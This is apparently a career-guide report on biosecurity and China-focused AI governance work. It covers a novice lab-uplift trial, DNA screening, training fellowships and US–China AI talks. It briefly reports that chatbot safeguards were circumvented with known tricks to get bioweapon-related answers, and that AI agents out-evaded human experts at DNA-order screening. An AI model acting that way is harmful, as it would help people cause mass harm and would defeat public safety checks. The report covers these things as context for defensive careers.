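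Outside experts who test chatbots have found gaps in these safeguards. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that users could sometimes get sensitive answers with well-known tricks. The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

Some of the concern comes from tests of knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic defences, wrote 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong. Three dozen leading experts, each answering part of the test, averaged 22%. Novices with AI help scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, so the novices evidently got much less out of the models than the models could produce.

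### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help carries over to physical work. The study gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. A randomly chosen 77 people could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Neither group received any instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

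The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The result is compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from about a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often.

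The AI group did better on some smaller measures. About 69% of the group learned to grow human cells, compared with 55% of the others, although this gap could also be chance. They managed it about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

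The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a specific reason for caution. It re-examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. Of the 60 people in the AI group who had asked for materials, the original study recorded 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so poor hand skills looked like the main obstacle.

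The notebooks, however, showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better advice would probably have helped more people succeed, but the overall success rate might not have reached 41%, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable.

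Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio hires and raises money for work on these threats, so a new trial with current models would be more convincing than its arguments. AI developers have only begun to run such trials. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer Reflection described a small comparison of how well two models helped novices plan. The comparison involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection was then at an early stage of running laboratory trials.

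Work on respirators and early detection also helps against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so the case for those jobs is sound whatever the results of the next trial. The case for jobs testing AI models depends much more on how dangerous the models turn out to be.

### Six kinds of work

**Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism. This work needs people with biological training to judge whether a suspicious sequence is dangerous, and engineers to build the screening software. AI is making screening harder. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that AI agents beat the median human expert at evading it. IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that promotes biosecurity standards, co-wrote a paper showing that screening software could catch proteins designed by AI, but needed patching.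 In *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, a member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team calls for a full-time team to test whether DNA suppliers and AI companies stop dangerous requests, which almost nobody does continuously.

**Early detection.** Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) lists vacancies at SecureBio's detection project in virology, laboratory management, partnerships and outbreak response. The first two need scientists with laboratory experience, and the other two probably suit people who can work with hospitals and public agencies.

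Software engineers can help combine data from different monitoring systems. Byron Cohen, an adviser at the US defence research agency DARPA who mentors one of the MATS projects, prefers applicants with software or machine-learning experience but asks for only basic familiarity with biological risk (MATS's *Byron Cohen*). Deciding which tools to build takes more knowledge. One project would compare the costs of AI tools for detecting pathogens. MATS's *Evan Fields* describes the mathematics as mostly arithmetic, but says the work requires a deep understanding of both pathogen detection and the AI tools.

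Work on protective equipment and clean air requires the least knowledge of biology. One of the ten projects is to ensure that by the end of 2027 at least three countries, with a combined population of 500 million, have enough respirators to protect every critical worker for six months. Buying the respirators, storing them and planning how to distribute them is a job for people from logistics or emergency management.

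Engineers can work on the equipment itself. In preliminary tests, tape and towels cut the hardest-to-filter particles in a room about thirtyfold. The project's goal is a guide that untrained households could follow to cut airborne particles at least a thousandfold for a week. MATS's *Aman Patel, Adin Richards*, which describes a research stream on these defences, says a background in engineering or physical science may help but is not required. The mentors care more about whether someone will call companies, build prototypes and try another approach when the first fails.

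**Medical countermeasures** are the vaccines, drugs and tests that doctors would use in an outbreak. Most people who develop them need laboratory or medical training. Others can help, for example by recruiting trial volunteers, as the nonprofit 1Day Sooner does, or by using AI to make clinical trials faster and cheaper.

Policy staff persuade governments to regulate DNA suppliers, pay for stockpiles and restrict the most dangerous research. They need to know how governments make decisions, and some also need other expertise, such as economics. In 2025, for example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was comparing the costs and benefits of compulsory DNA screening with those of the current voluntary guidance. Scientists can gain government experience through AAAS fellowships, which place them in the US federal government for a year, or through Horizon placements in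 Washington, which last up to two years (Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities*).

Some policy subjects have so few specialists that newcomers may become useful quickly. About ten people work full-time on mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Scientists fear these bacteria could evade immune defences and spread almost unchecked. The Coefficient Giving author thinks a serious newcomer could become a strong voice on the subject in their country within months. That seems most plausible for someone who already knows the relevant officials.

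**Testing AI models.** AI companies need people who can test whether a model gives dangerous biological help and whether its safeguards work. In October 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a lead engineer or scientist on chemical and biological risk. MATS's *SecureBio AI* asks test designers for both biosecurity knowledge and experience of engineering with language models. It asks those who study how an attack might happen for scepticism and clear reasoning instead. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices also needs statisticians and laboratory staff.

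### What five programmes offer

| Programme | People it seeks | Format | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal's Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | Students, engineers, founders, policy researchers and others, with no biology required | 9 weeks in London | £6,000–£8,000 stipend, travel, help with accommodation |
| AIxBio research fellowship | PhD students, early-career researchers and professionals from related fields | 8 weeks at first, later 10, in Cambridge, UK | Fully funded |
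| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity (ELBI) | People with a graduate degree, doctoral students, or professionals with at least 3 years' relevant experience | Part-time, about 10 months | Sponsored workshops |
| Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) bootcamp | Professionals with at least 10 years' experience | Online course and 2.5 days in the US | Travel costs |
| MATS biosecurity track | Researchers whose skills match a particular mentor's project | 10 weeks in Berkeley and London | $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel, computing |

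Pivotal, which is better known for its AI safety fellowships, planned a first biodefence cohort of at least 20 fellows. Their stipends alone would cost £120,000 to £160,000. Fellows work with an outside mentor on a paper, a policy brief or a more practical project, and those with strong projects can get up to two more months of funding. The main programme ended on 2 October 2026, so few fellows will have had time to change careers.

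ERA, a Cambridge organisation that runs AI research fellowships, launched the AIxBio fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Grace Braithwaite, who runs the hub, reported in spring 2026 that around half of the first cohort were already in biosecurity jobs. She did not say how many people that was, what the jobs were or whether anyone had held one before the fellowship. According to its announcement, the fellowship was open to any adult, but an advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), is aimed at graduate students.

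ELBI looks for people who have already started a career. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) names 25 fellows for 2026, including staff of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the European Commission, the UK Home Office and SecureBio. The programme has more than 330 alumni. Most of the new fellows already had relevant jobs, so whether they take on more responsibility would be a better measure of ELBI's effect than how many work in biosecurity afterwards. Pivotal lists one of the new fellows, Maximilian Görlitz, as a mentor, so programmes for established people may also indirectly help beginners.

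The CSR bootcamp suits someone who already understands government or national security and needs to learn about biological threats. It gives priority to citizens of NATO countries and four Indo-Pacific partners. These details come from *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*, an AI-written listing, so applicants should check them with CSR.

MATS spends far more on each fellow than Pivotal does. Over ten weeks, the stipend and an $8,000 monthly computing budget would come to about $30,000 per person, before housing and meals. That may be worthwhile for people who test AI models, but someone working on respirators would need little of the computing budget. The first biosecurity track was due to end on 4 December 2026, with extensions of 6 to 12 months for some fellows.

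### Does the field need newcomers without biology training?

According to *10 big projects*, about 160 people worldwide work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology. It calls the idea that good biosecurity work requires a background in biology a common misconception, and suggests that commitment, judgement and the ability to get things done are scarcer. Pivotal argues that so few people work in the field that even one cohort of its fellows matters a lot. If all 20 fellows stayed in the field, they would increase the total of 160 by an eighth.

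The 160 figure is one person's count, and it excludes people who work on infectious disease or biodefence for other reasons. Some of them could probably move into this work faster than a beginner could learn the subject. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs a programme for biosecurity inventors, takes a more cautious view, saying that applicants generally don't need a biology background but that progress in some areas will be hard without one (Renaissance Philanthropy's *Big if True Science Accelerator (BiTS)*). Even among the ten projects, one, a team that would show policymakers what AI models can do, calls for credible biology expertise.

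The October 2025 newsletter gives little reason to expect many junior posts, though one newsletter can't show how many jobs exist. It mentioned openings for a vice president at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and several grantmakers, as well as the posts at OpenAI and SecureBio's detection project. The grantmaking jobs required no biology, but the only post described as junior was a software engineering job that SecureBio planned to advertise soon.

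Supervision is another limit. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, written by someone who helps students enter the field, agrees that newcomers need no biology, but says that the community tends to cater for mid-career and senior people and that finding mentors has been the biggest constraint on the research programmes its author has run. Technical AI safety has the same problem.

Coefficient Giving is looking for people to lead projects and says it is eager to fund them. That could suit a former logistics manager ready to start an organisation. A new graduate may need a salary, a manager and a clear task, which a list of unclaimed projects doesn't provide. Before taking in 20 newcomers, a programme could ask employers and funders how many they would support afterwards and on which projects. Work on protective equipment is a sensible place to start, because people can contribute before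 they know much biology.

### Changes in public funding

Some biosecurity jobs depend on government budgets. SFist reports that by April 2026 the Trump administration had scaled back some biodefence funding and oversight, and that important federal posts remained unfilled. The 2025 federal hiring freeze had already closed many routes into government jobs. In July 2025 the journal *Science* reported that the US National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of pathogen studies over concerns that the research could make the pathogens more dangerous.

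Despite cuts elsewhere, the president's proposed 2026 budget set aside $50 million for a "Biothreat Radar" to detect new threats. A major grant also allowed SecureBio's detection project to expand and hire. Any scientists or officials who lost public jobs would be strong candidates for these roles.

This leaves the field more reliant on private money, especially from Coefficient Giving. It has funded ELBI, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and SecureBio, and its staff mentor fellows at Pivotal and MATS. If its priorities changed, the training programmes and the jobs they lead to could both shrink.

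### Recruiting people for work with dangerous knowledge

Biosecurity recruiters may be unable to explain in public exactly which threats worry them or what a job would involve, because those details could be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm if it spread. In a forum discussion of *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, one participant blamed this caution for the lack of good routes into work on the worst biological risks. Another agreed that it had "smothered a lot of talent development". These are two people's impressions, but they help explain why biosecurity got fellowships of this kind later than AI safety did.

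Programmes now ask about applicants' attitudes as well as their ability. MATS expects its biosecurity fellows to engage seriously with information hazards, and Renaissance Philanthropy looks for inventors who have thought about how others could misuse their technology. ELBI requires two letters of recommendation and a personal statement, and excludes people from countries under US embargoes or sanctions (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*). None of these checks can reliably reveal an applicant's intentions, and a programme cannot judge someone's character from their nationality.

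Limiting what each person learns is safer than relying on selection alone. Someone who designs air filters never needs to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a programme can recruit widely for that work. Someone who tests AI models' safeguards may see much more sensitive material. A programme could admit people to that work only after checking their references and watching how they handle less sensitive work. It could also have experts review results before publication, as Hong and colleagues did. For one of IBBIS's papers, a leading journal has endorsed a similar arrangement, in which access to the hazardous data depends on who requests it.

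If a programme vets applicants using only references from people it already knows, it will favour insiders and turn away the engineers and officials it says it needs. It can reduce this problem by accepting references from past supervisors in any field and asking them how the applicant handled confidential information or dangerous materials.

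## China-focused roles: work inside China, outside it and between the two

China-focused work also depends on trust, but governments do much of the vetting. A researcher who has spent years in Beijing may know the people who draft China's AI rules, and an American security official may see those contacts as a risk. It helps to decide early which country's institutions you hope to join.

The most detailed career guide is 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, which lists Chinese think tanks as of 2026. The charity labels it a "shallow investigation", less thorough than its other reviews of policy careers, so its advice is worth checking with employers.

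### Jobs inside China

Some Chinese AI companies employ people to make models safer. 80,000 Hours suggests looking at DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI, among others. Most of the companies it lists have done some relevant work, such as testing whether users can trick a model into misbehaving. Applicants need a strong graduate degree, published research and experience at a major company, roughly as they would in California. 80,000 Hours recommends these jobs only under managers who already care about the risks, because an employee may find it hard to persuade managers who don't.

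The companies also need lawyers and policy staff. DeepSeek has advertised compliance jobs with titles such as "AGI Legal Counsel" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Tencent and Alibaba have research institutes that present their views on policy.

University laboratories offer more freedom to publish. Peking University and Tsinghua University have AI safety groups. Many departments have close ties to government, so a senior professor may get to help draft policy.

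Most Chinese think tanks have government ties, which give their researchers a more direct route to officials than many British or American researchers have. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for example, belongs to the industry ministry. The strongest candidates have a degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering from a top Chinese university, preferably followed by one in public policy. A history graduate who would do well in Washington would be at a disadvantage for these jobs.

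Chinese citizenship matters most in these state-linked jobs. 80,000 Hours found few formal bans on foreigners, but China's State Secrets Law exposes them to legal risk if they handle sensitive government information, and employers are unlikely to give them such work. Technical jobs are more open. In October 2025 China launched the K visa, which lets foreign scientists and engineers stay longer and on more flexible terms. Most jobs in China are still difficult to do well without strong Chinese.

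### Jobs studying China from elsewhere

Analysts at Western think tanks follow Chinese AI policy, explain it to officials and journalists, and recommend a response. Staff of CSET, GovAI and the Center for a New American Security have testified before the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. Useful degrees include international relations, China studies and security studies. Probably only a small fraction of these jobs require a security clearance.

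Western AI companies rarely advertise policy jobs focused on China. Someone already on the policy team might create one by starting a research exchange with a Chinese laboratory, or by warning colleagues how an announcement will sound in Beijing. Smaller research groups such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk may also want China expertise, but 80,000 Hours doesn't know how many full-time staff they could take on. It suggests offering to work for them on contract.

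Governments also employ China specialists. The charity has not investigated those jobs in detail, which is a large gap in its advice because anyone who wants to negotiate with China would most likely work for a government.

### Work between the two

Translators let each side read what the other has written. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, has pointed out that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western coverage of AI, while English readers wait much longer for Chinese material. CSET and DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translate policy documents, and native Mandarin speakers have advised on Chinese editions of English books about AI risk. Full-time jobs of this kind are scarce, so many translators would have to combine them with other work.

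Other people organise "track-two" dialogues, in which scientists, former officials and other experts meet without formally representing their governments. Participants can test an idea before any official has to defend it. The speakers are usually eminent, while younger people are more likely to write briefing papers, work as interpreters, or find out which topics each side is willing to discuss.

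Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing, does some of this work and publishes reports on AI safety in China. Two of its leaders, who spoke on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), have the mix of experience that helps. Brian Tse, the founder, studied at the University of Hong Kong and is a policy affiliate of GovAI. Kwan Yee Ng studied at the London School of Economics and Peking University, and helped write the international scientific report on AI safety chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

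The table combines the advice from 80,000 Hours with the citizenship rules described earlier. The last column is mostly inferred from what each job involves.

| Work | Language | Degree or experience | Citizenship | Useful contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research at Chinese companies and universities | Strong Chinese | Leading graduate school, published AI research | Few formal limits, but foreigners need a visa | AI researchers in China and abroad |
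| Chinese state-linked think tanks | Strong Chinese | Technical degree from a top Chinese university, ideally with public policy | Chinese citizenship is a major advantage | Chinese officials and professors |
| Western think tanks | Mandarin helps | International relations, China studies or security studies | Matters mainly for jobs with a clearance | Policymakers, journalists, Chinese scholars |
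| Western AI companies | Mandarin helps | AI policy work and a background in China | Permission to work | Chinese laboratories |
| Western governments | Depends on the post | Policy experience | Usually restricted, sometimes with a clearance | Officials at home |
| Translation | Excellent English and Chinese | Technology translation | Rarely matters | Publishers and AI researchers |
| Track-two dialogues, Concordia AI | English and Chinese | International relations or AI policy | Rarely matters, and mixed teams help | People whom both sides trust |

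### How one job can rule out another

Living in China is the best way to learn how its institutions work, but it can make a US security clearance harder to get. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that a long stay or close, continuing contact with Chinese citizens could cause problems. People have told 80,000 Hours that some Western government jobs may be closed even to those who have only visited the country.

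The US government sends a mixed message, since its Boren Awards fund language study for people who want federal jobs, with China among the preferred destinations. Experience in China need not rule out a government career. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1998 and 2005, and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. But he worked for foreign news organisations, and 80,000 Hours expects people who have worked for bodies linked to the Chinese state to face more trouble.

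Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are all under US trade restrictions, so an engineer who joins one of them may later find it harder to get a clearance or to work on sensitive projects with American partners. An American who wants to keep both options open could study Chinese on a Boren Award and then join a think tank at home. They would learn less about Chinese AI companies than they would working at Z.ai, but their choice would be much easier to explain to a clearance investigator.

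Chinese citizens face obstacles both in China and abroad. Studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify them from some public jobs in China. But the examples 80,000 Hours gives are police posts, so the rule may have little effect on someone who hopes to advise a technology ministry. In the United States, the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp rise in early 2025 in investigations of researchers with ties to China. In Britain, under rules from September 2020, Chinese students need security vetting before they can take a postgraduate course in AI. They can ask the university how long this takes before they give up another offer.

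Politics can also interrupt the career of someone who has broken no rules. In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, Europe's leading think tank on the country, in a dispute over European sanctions on Chinese officials. China's sanctions barred the people and institutions they covered from travelling to China or doing business there. 80,000 Hours still cites them as a warning to China analysts but doesn't discuss whether China has since lifted them. Applicants may want to ask the institute directly, because an analyst who cannot visit China will struggle to keep contacts there.

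### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

For someone who wants to work on AI safety for a government, China's closest equivalent to Britain's AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

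The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was a network of existing institutions with no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. The UK's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions and, to a lesser extent, to advise the government. It did not test models itself, although several members did, including BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its leaders said they had government support, but the exact relationship was unclear.

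Translators matter because they can catch small details that an analyst reading only English would miss. For example, the association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the organisers may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

If CnAISDA still has no staff of its own, people who want to contribute will have to apply to its members. Tsinghua University is the centre of the network, and the association's address and telephone number are both there. Three of the people most involved also work at Tsinghua:

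- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings.
- Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, runs an institute on AI governance and is dean of the Schwarzman Scholars programme.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a centre that has long held talks with American think tanks about AI and security.

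A beginner may find some of these places hard to enter. Fu's centre is very influential, but according to 80,000 Hours its members are mostly retired officials. Schwarzman Scholars is easier for foreigners to approach, since about 80% of its students come from outside China.

Singer and colleagues finished their study in June 2025 and expected that CnAISDA's duties might change. They thought the Chinese government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions, and that economic growth remained the priority at home. If they are right, CnAISDA may create more work for diplomats and policy researchers than for people who test models.

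### What the US–China dialogue means for jobs

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. China counts a discussion during trade talks in September as the first session, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and called the session planned for November the first. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

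US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said US-China AI talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the danger of terrorists or criminals obtaining cyber or biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also wanted the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Work on these subjects requires knowledge of evaluations or biosecurity as well as China.

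Progress since then has been modest. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a separate session of the dialogue or hiring staff to run it. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

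The dialogue may therefore create very few jobs at first. An incident channel needs officials who can judge a technical warning quickly and interpreters who won't turn "may have escaped" into "has escaped", but both governments could assign existing staff to this work. Bessent has been the main American spokesman, and the September session took place within trade talks, so a job at the Treasury might bring someone closer to the dialogue than a job at an AI institute.

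Other events could stop it from growing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent abroad. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Fu Ying's centre, had suggested in May that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). An international regulator with a large staff therefore looks unlikely while he is president.

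A course designed solely for the dialogue would not be worth running until one of the governments describes the posts it wants to fill. It would be safer to train people for existing jobs in model testing or China analysis. Officials could then bring them in temporarily if the talks expand.

### How many people do this work?

80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on improving coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance. It starts from a guess that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work on AI governance, then guesses that less than 10% of them work on this problem:

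1,000 × 10% = 100

Both inputs are upper limits, so the answer is too. The charity's claim that "around 100" people were doing the work as of 2021 therefore doesn't follow.

The second guess comes from an October 2021 count at GovAI and the Partnership on AI, where 3 of 60 staff (5%) worked on China-related topics. That share would give 50 people out of 1,000. The count is so small that, even if the 60 had been a random sample of the field, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people. They were not a random sample, and neither organisation is Chinese, so a count that included Concordia AI or Tsinghua could give a very different result.

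Applying the same 5% to the roughly 500 non-technical workers in the 2025 headcount would give about 25 people, though that headcount missed some employers of China analysts. The field was probably small in 2021, but nobody has published a good estimate of its size today.

The field's small size also doesn't prove that employers need more people. 80,000 Hours argues that each additional person should have a large effect, other things being equal, but it doesn't know how many jobs Western companies or research groups could offer. Its 2025 survey reported a shortage of Mandarin speakers, which is slightly better evidence of unmet demand.

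### Why the typical person may achieve little

80,000 Hours expects the median person on this path to have little impact, because four conditions must all hold for someone to have a large one. The person must be in a position to influence an important decision and have the judgement to improve it. AI must turn out to matter enormously. The coordination problem must be solvable, but not so easy that others would have solved it anyway.

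The charity gives no probabilities, but if the four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, all four would hold about 6% of the time. The charity still recommends the path to people who suit it, because the few who succeed could do a lot of good and the others would have skills that many employers want.

A training programme can improve its graduates' judgement and help them into good posts, but it can't control whether the two governments are able to cooperate. If they aren't, all 20 members of a cohort could fail, however well the programme chose them. The programme can reduce that risk by preparing some of them for jobs that would be useful without cooperation, such as analysing Chinese policy for a European government.

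### How field-builders have looked for people

In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours set a target of at least 10 people in the effective altruism community who had spent three years or more living in China or studying the relevant subjects. It wanted about four of them to specialise in AI. To reach this target, it thought more than 30 people should seriously try the path and the community should build a network of over 100 within two years. The charity has since seen more people exploring the area, but gives no number.

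The guide was aimed at people who were interested in China and good at humanities research. Readers who were unsure could try studying there for a month, and the charity offered to help them look for funding. Its advisers can sometimes introduce people to a specialist.

Scholarships offer a longer trial. Schwarzman Scholars at Tsinghua and the Yenching Academy at Peking University each provide a year of study and introductions to influential people. Yenching has more humanities courses. Both accept Chinese and foreign students and are extremely competitive. General fellowships such as GovAI's can suit people who already know China and need experience in AI policy.

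Reading lists cost much less. Jeffrey Ding, Brian Tse and two colleagues wrote a syllabus on AI and China, and volunteers later turned the readings from a six-week discussion group into a long public list, which they updated in June 2025. Newcomers can use a list to find good sources, but they won't learn from it how a Chinese ministry makes decisions or meet anyone who works there.

Learning Chinese is the slowest part of the training. 80,000 Hours estimates that an English speaker can learn conversational Chinese in 6 to 18 months of full-time study, while formal written Chinese takes several years. Reaching a conversational level would cost roughly $9,000 to $31,000 per person, based on 80,000 Hours' figures for classes and living costs in Beijing. Teaching AI policy to someone who already reads Chinese is faster. Possible candidates include technology translators, journalists who have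 worked in China, and Chinese graduates of Western universities, although the graduates may not be eligible for government jobs in China or the West.

### Does Western-led outreach work in China?

Lao Mein, a writer in China, strongly criticised this recruiting in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), arguing that supporters of effective altruism had spent more than five years trying to build a field there and had failed. Lao Mein wrote that most people on the relevant Chinese forums were foreigners or lived abroad, and that they mainly repeated Western ideas. Lao Mein thought Chinese colleagues found it naive to choose a career to change the world. They would discuss AI risk, but typically said they would consider working on it if a company paid well.

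Some readers objected that the post offered almost no evidence. Another reader, who had left China in 2015, knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good and warned against generalising about such a large country. The claim that no field existed looks dated. By 2025, Singer and colleagues could point to a noticeable increase in Chinese safety research and to safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies. But established scientists and former officials had led much of that progress, which fits Lao Mein's view that safety would spread more easily if it were not tied to effective altruism.

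80,000 Hours advised against mass outreach in China. It feared that a bad first impression would last for years and that the government, which is often wary of grassroots groups, might blacklist an organisation. Early translators had already used a Chinese term for "effective altruism" that suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, and one translation of "existential risk" closely resembled the name of a computer game.

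The charity and its critic disagree more about whom to recruit. The 2018 guide preferred Chinese citizens who were heavily involved in effective altruism in the West. Western organisations would trust them easily, but they might have less credibility with engineers in Beijing. Lao Mein suggested looking at bright students and recently laid-off researchers who wanted to enter a new field early. A recruiter could try this by advertising a well-paid safety job in Chinese, without mentioning any movement, and comparing the applicants with those who come through existing networks.

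### Helping a rival or an authoritarian government

American policymakers worry that technical cooperation could improve Chinese systems with military uses, and some have proposed laws to restrict joint AI research. Bessent argues that keeping a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Supporters of cooperation reply that an accident or an engineered pandemic could harm people everywhere, so each country benefits when the other is careful.

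Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on the job. Translating a published regulation gives China almost no military advantage, but joining a Chinese company's research team could, because methods that make a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army. 80,000 Hours accepts that safety staff at Chinese companies might simply speed up AI development and make the race more dangerous. Jobs in the West carry a similar risk, since analysts at national security think tanks may face pressure to help their own country stay ahead.

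At a Chinese AI company, "safety" work can also include censorship. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess their models, but Singer and colleagues explain that the main purpose was to prevent politically sensitive output. A compliance officer who took a job to prevent disasters might spend much of the week enforcing censorship. Some Chinese laboratories test for catastrophic risks, for example by checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Before accepting an offer, a candidate should ask what the team tested last year and what the company did when a model failed.

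## Matching groups of candidates to roles: courses, fellowships, placements and advice

An engineer, a former official and a recent graduate may all want the same policy job but lack different things. The engineer may never have written a briefing, and the official may know little about AI. The graduate may have learned to write briefings and studied AI, but have nobody whose recommendation an employer trusts. Programmes differ in which of these gaps they can fill and in how much they cost.

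### What each kind of programme supplies

Introductory courses, such as BlueDot's free one, are the cheapest way to gain knowledge. They suit someone who already has work experience, such as ten years in a ministry. They help a graduate less, because a certificate doesn't show an employer how well someone works.

Research fellowships also give candidates a finished piece of work and a supervisor who watched them produce it. Fellows on GovAI's research track spend two weeks exploring the field, then choose a question and write something like a report, journal article or op-ed. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* is a similar three-month program in Washington, with more attention to American politics and working with both parties.

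The supervisor's reference may help a fellow more than the report does. Employers told MATS that they gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely call their students brilliant, but trusted assessments from AI safety researchers they knew. Some also found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

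Applied tracks offer similar support to people who don't plan to do research. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, past fellows have organised an event, managed a policy engagement project and planned communications for a new AI safety organisation. The applied track has the same pay and length as the research track. An events manager from another industry would finish with a relevant project and a mentor who could vouch for it.

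Placements give people a job inside an institution, with a manager, colleagues and deadlines. They suit people who know the subject but have never worked in government or policy. They cost the most because someone has to pay a salary for months or years.

Experienced people may only need advice. Successif and High Impact Professionals help them work out how to move into the field. They can get advice without leaving their jobs, but an adviser can't supply a work sample or a vacancy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists both organisations among those trying to bring in experienced people, but argues that the field still has no way to do this for large numbers of them.

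Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, describes a newer part-time remote programme that offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000. Its second cohort had 45 participants, and it had approved 15 grants since April 2025. Horizon hoped to reach 100 to 150 people a year and give out at least $1 million. That would pay for only ten grants of the maximum size, so most participants should expect much less or nothing.

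| Programme | Mainly supplies | Suits someone who | Does not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course (BlueDot) | Knowledge | Has professional experience but knows little about AI risk | Proof of ability, a post |
| Research fellowship (GovAI, IAPS) | Work sample, reference, contacts | Can write and analyse but has no record in AI policy | Daily experience of government |
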